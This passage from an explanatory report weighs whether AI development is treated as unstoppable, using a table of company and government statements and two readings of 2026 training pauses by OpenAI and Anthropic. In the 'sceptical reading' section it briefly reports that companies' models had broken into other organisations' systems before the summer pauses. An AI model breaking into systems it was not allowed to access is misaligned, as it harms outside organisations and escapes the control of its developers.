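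| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Careful developers should lead if AI is coming regardless | Stated as a condition |
| Anthropic's pause rule, 2026 | Less careful competitors would continue | Stated about competitors |
| Blumenthal on a pause, 2023 | Nobody is enforcing any rules | Stated about politics |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | The United States must lead | Inferred |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies can police themselves | Inferred |
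| Chip export controls | Slow China's progress | Contradicted |
| Delay to the EU's rules, 2026 | Technical standards are late | Hardly any sign |

Companies stated the belief more often than governments did. A company has to explain why it is building something it calls dangerous, and "someone else will" is a ready answer. Governments mostly talked about leading in AI. An official who thinks AI is unstoppable would see no point in a treaty, but one who fears only that China will get ahead might accept a treaty if both sides could verify compliance.

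### Two readings of 2026

On the more hopeful reading, market forces left the companies free to stop, and they did so several times. OpenAI twice interrupted some of its most valuable training and shelved a flagship product. It says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic postponed its next model 11 days after selling shares to the public, when new investors were watching its growth. No law required any of these decisions, and the companies made them while competitors kept releasing models.

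On the more sceptical reading, the pauses were too short and partial to affect the race. The complete stops lasted days or weeks, smaller training runs often continued, and OpenAI was selling a newer Astra within about two months of shelving the old one. Except for Anthropic's delay in November, the companies were also responding to problems with their own models. Before the summer pauses, those models had broken into other organisations' systems. This damaged the companies' reputations, so they bore an unusually large share of the harm. They might not stop for a danger that would mostly harm strangers.

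Anthropic's delay is the best evidence for the hopeful reading because no accident forced it, though self-interest could also explain it. Laws like those Amodei proposed would bind his competitors, and a company that has already paid for strict security would find them easier to obey. The laws may still be a good idea, and Anthropic is bearing the cost of the delay before any such law exists. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. An extension would cost more than the first six weeks because OpenAI and Google are already selling newer models.
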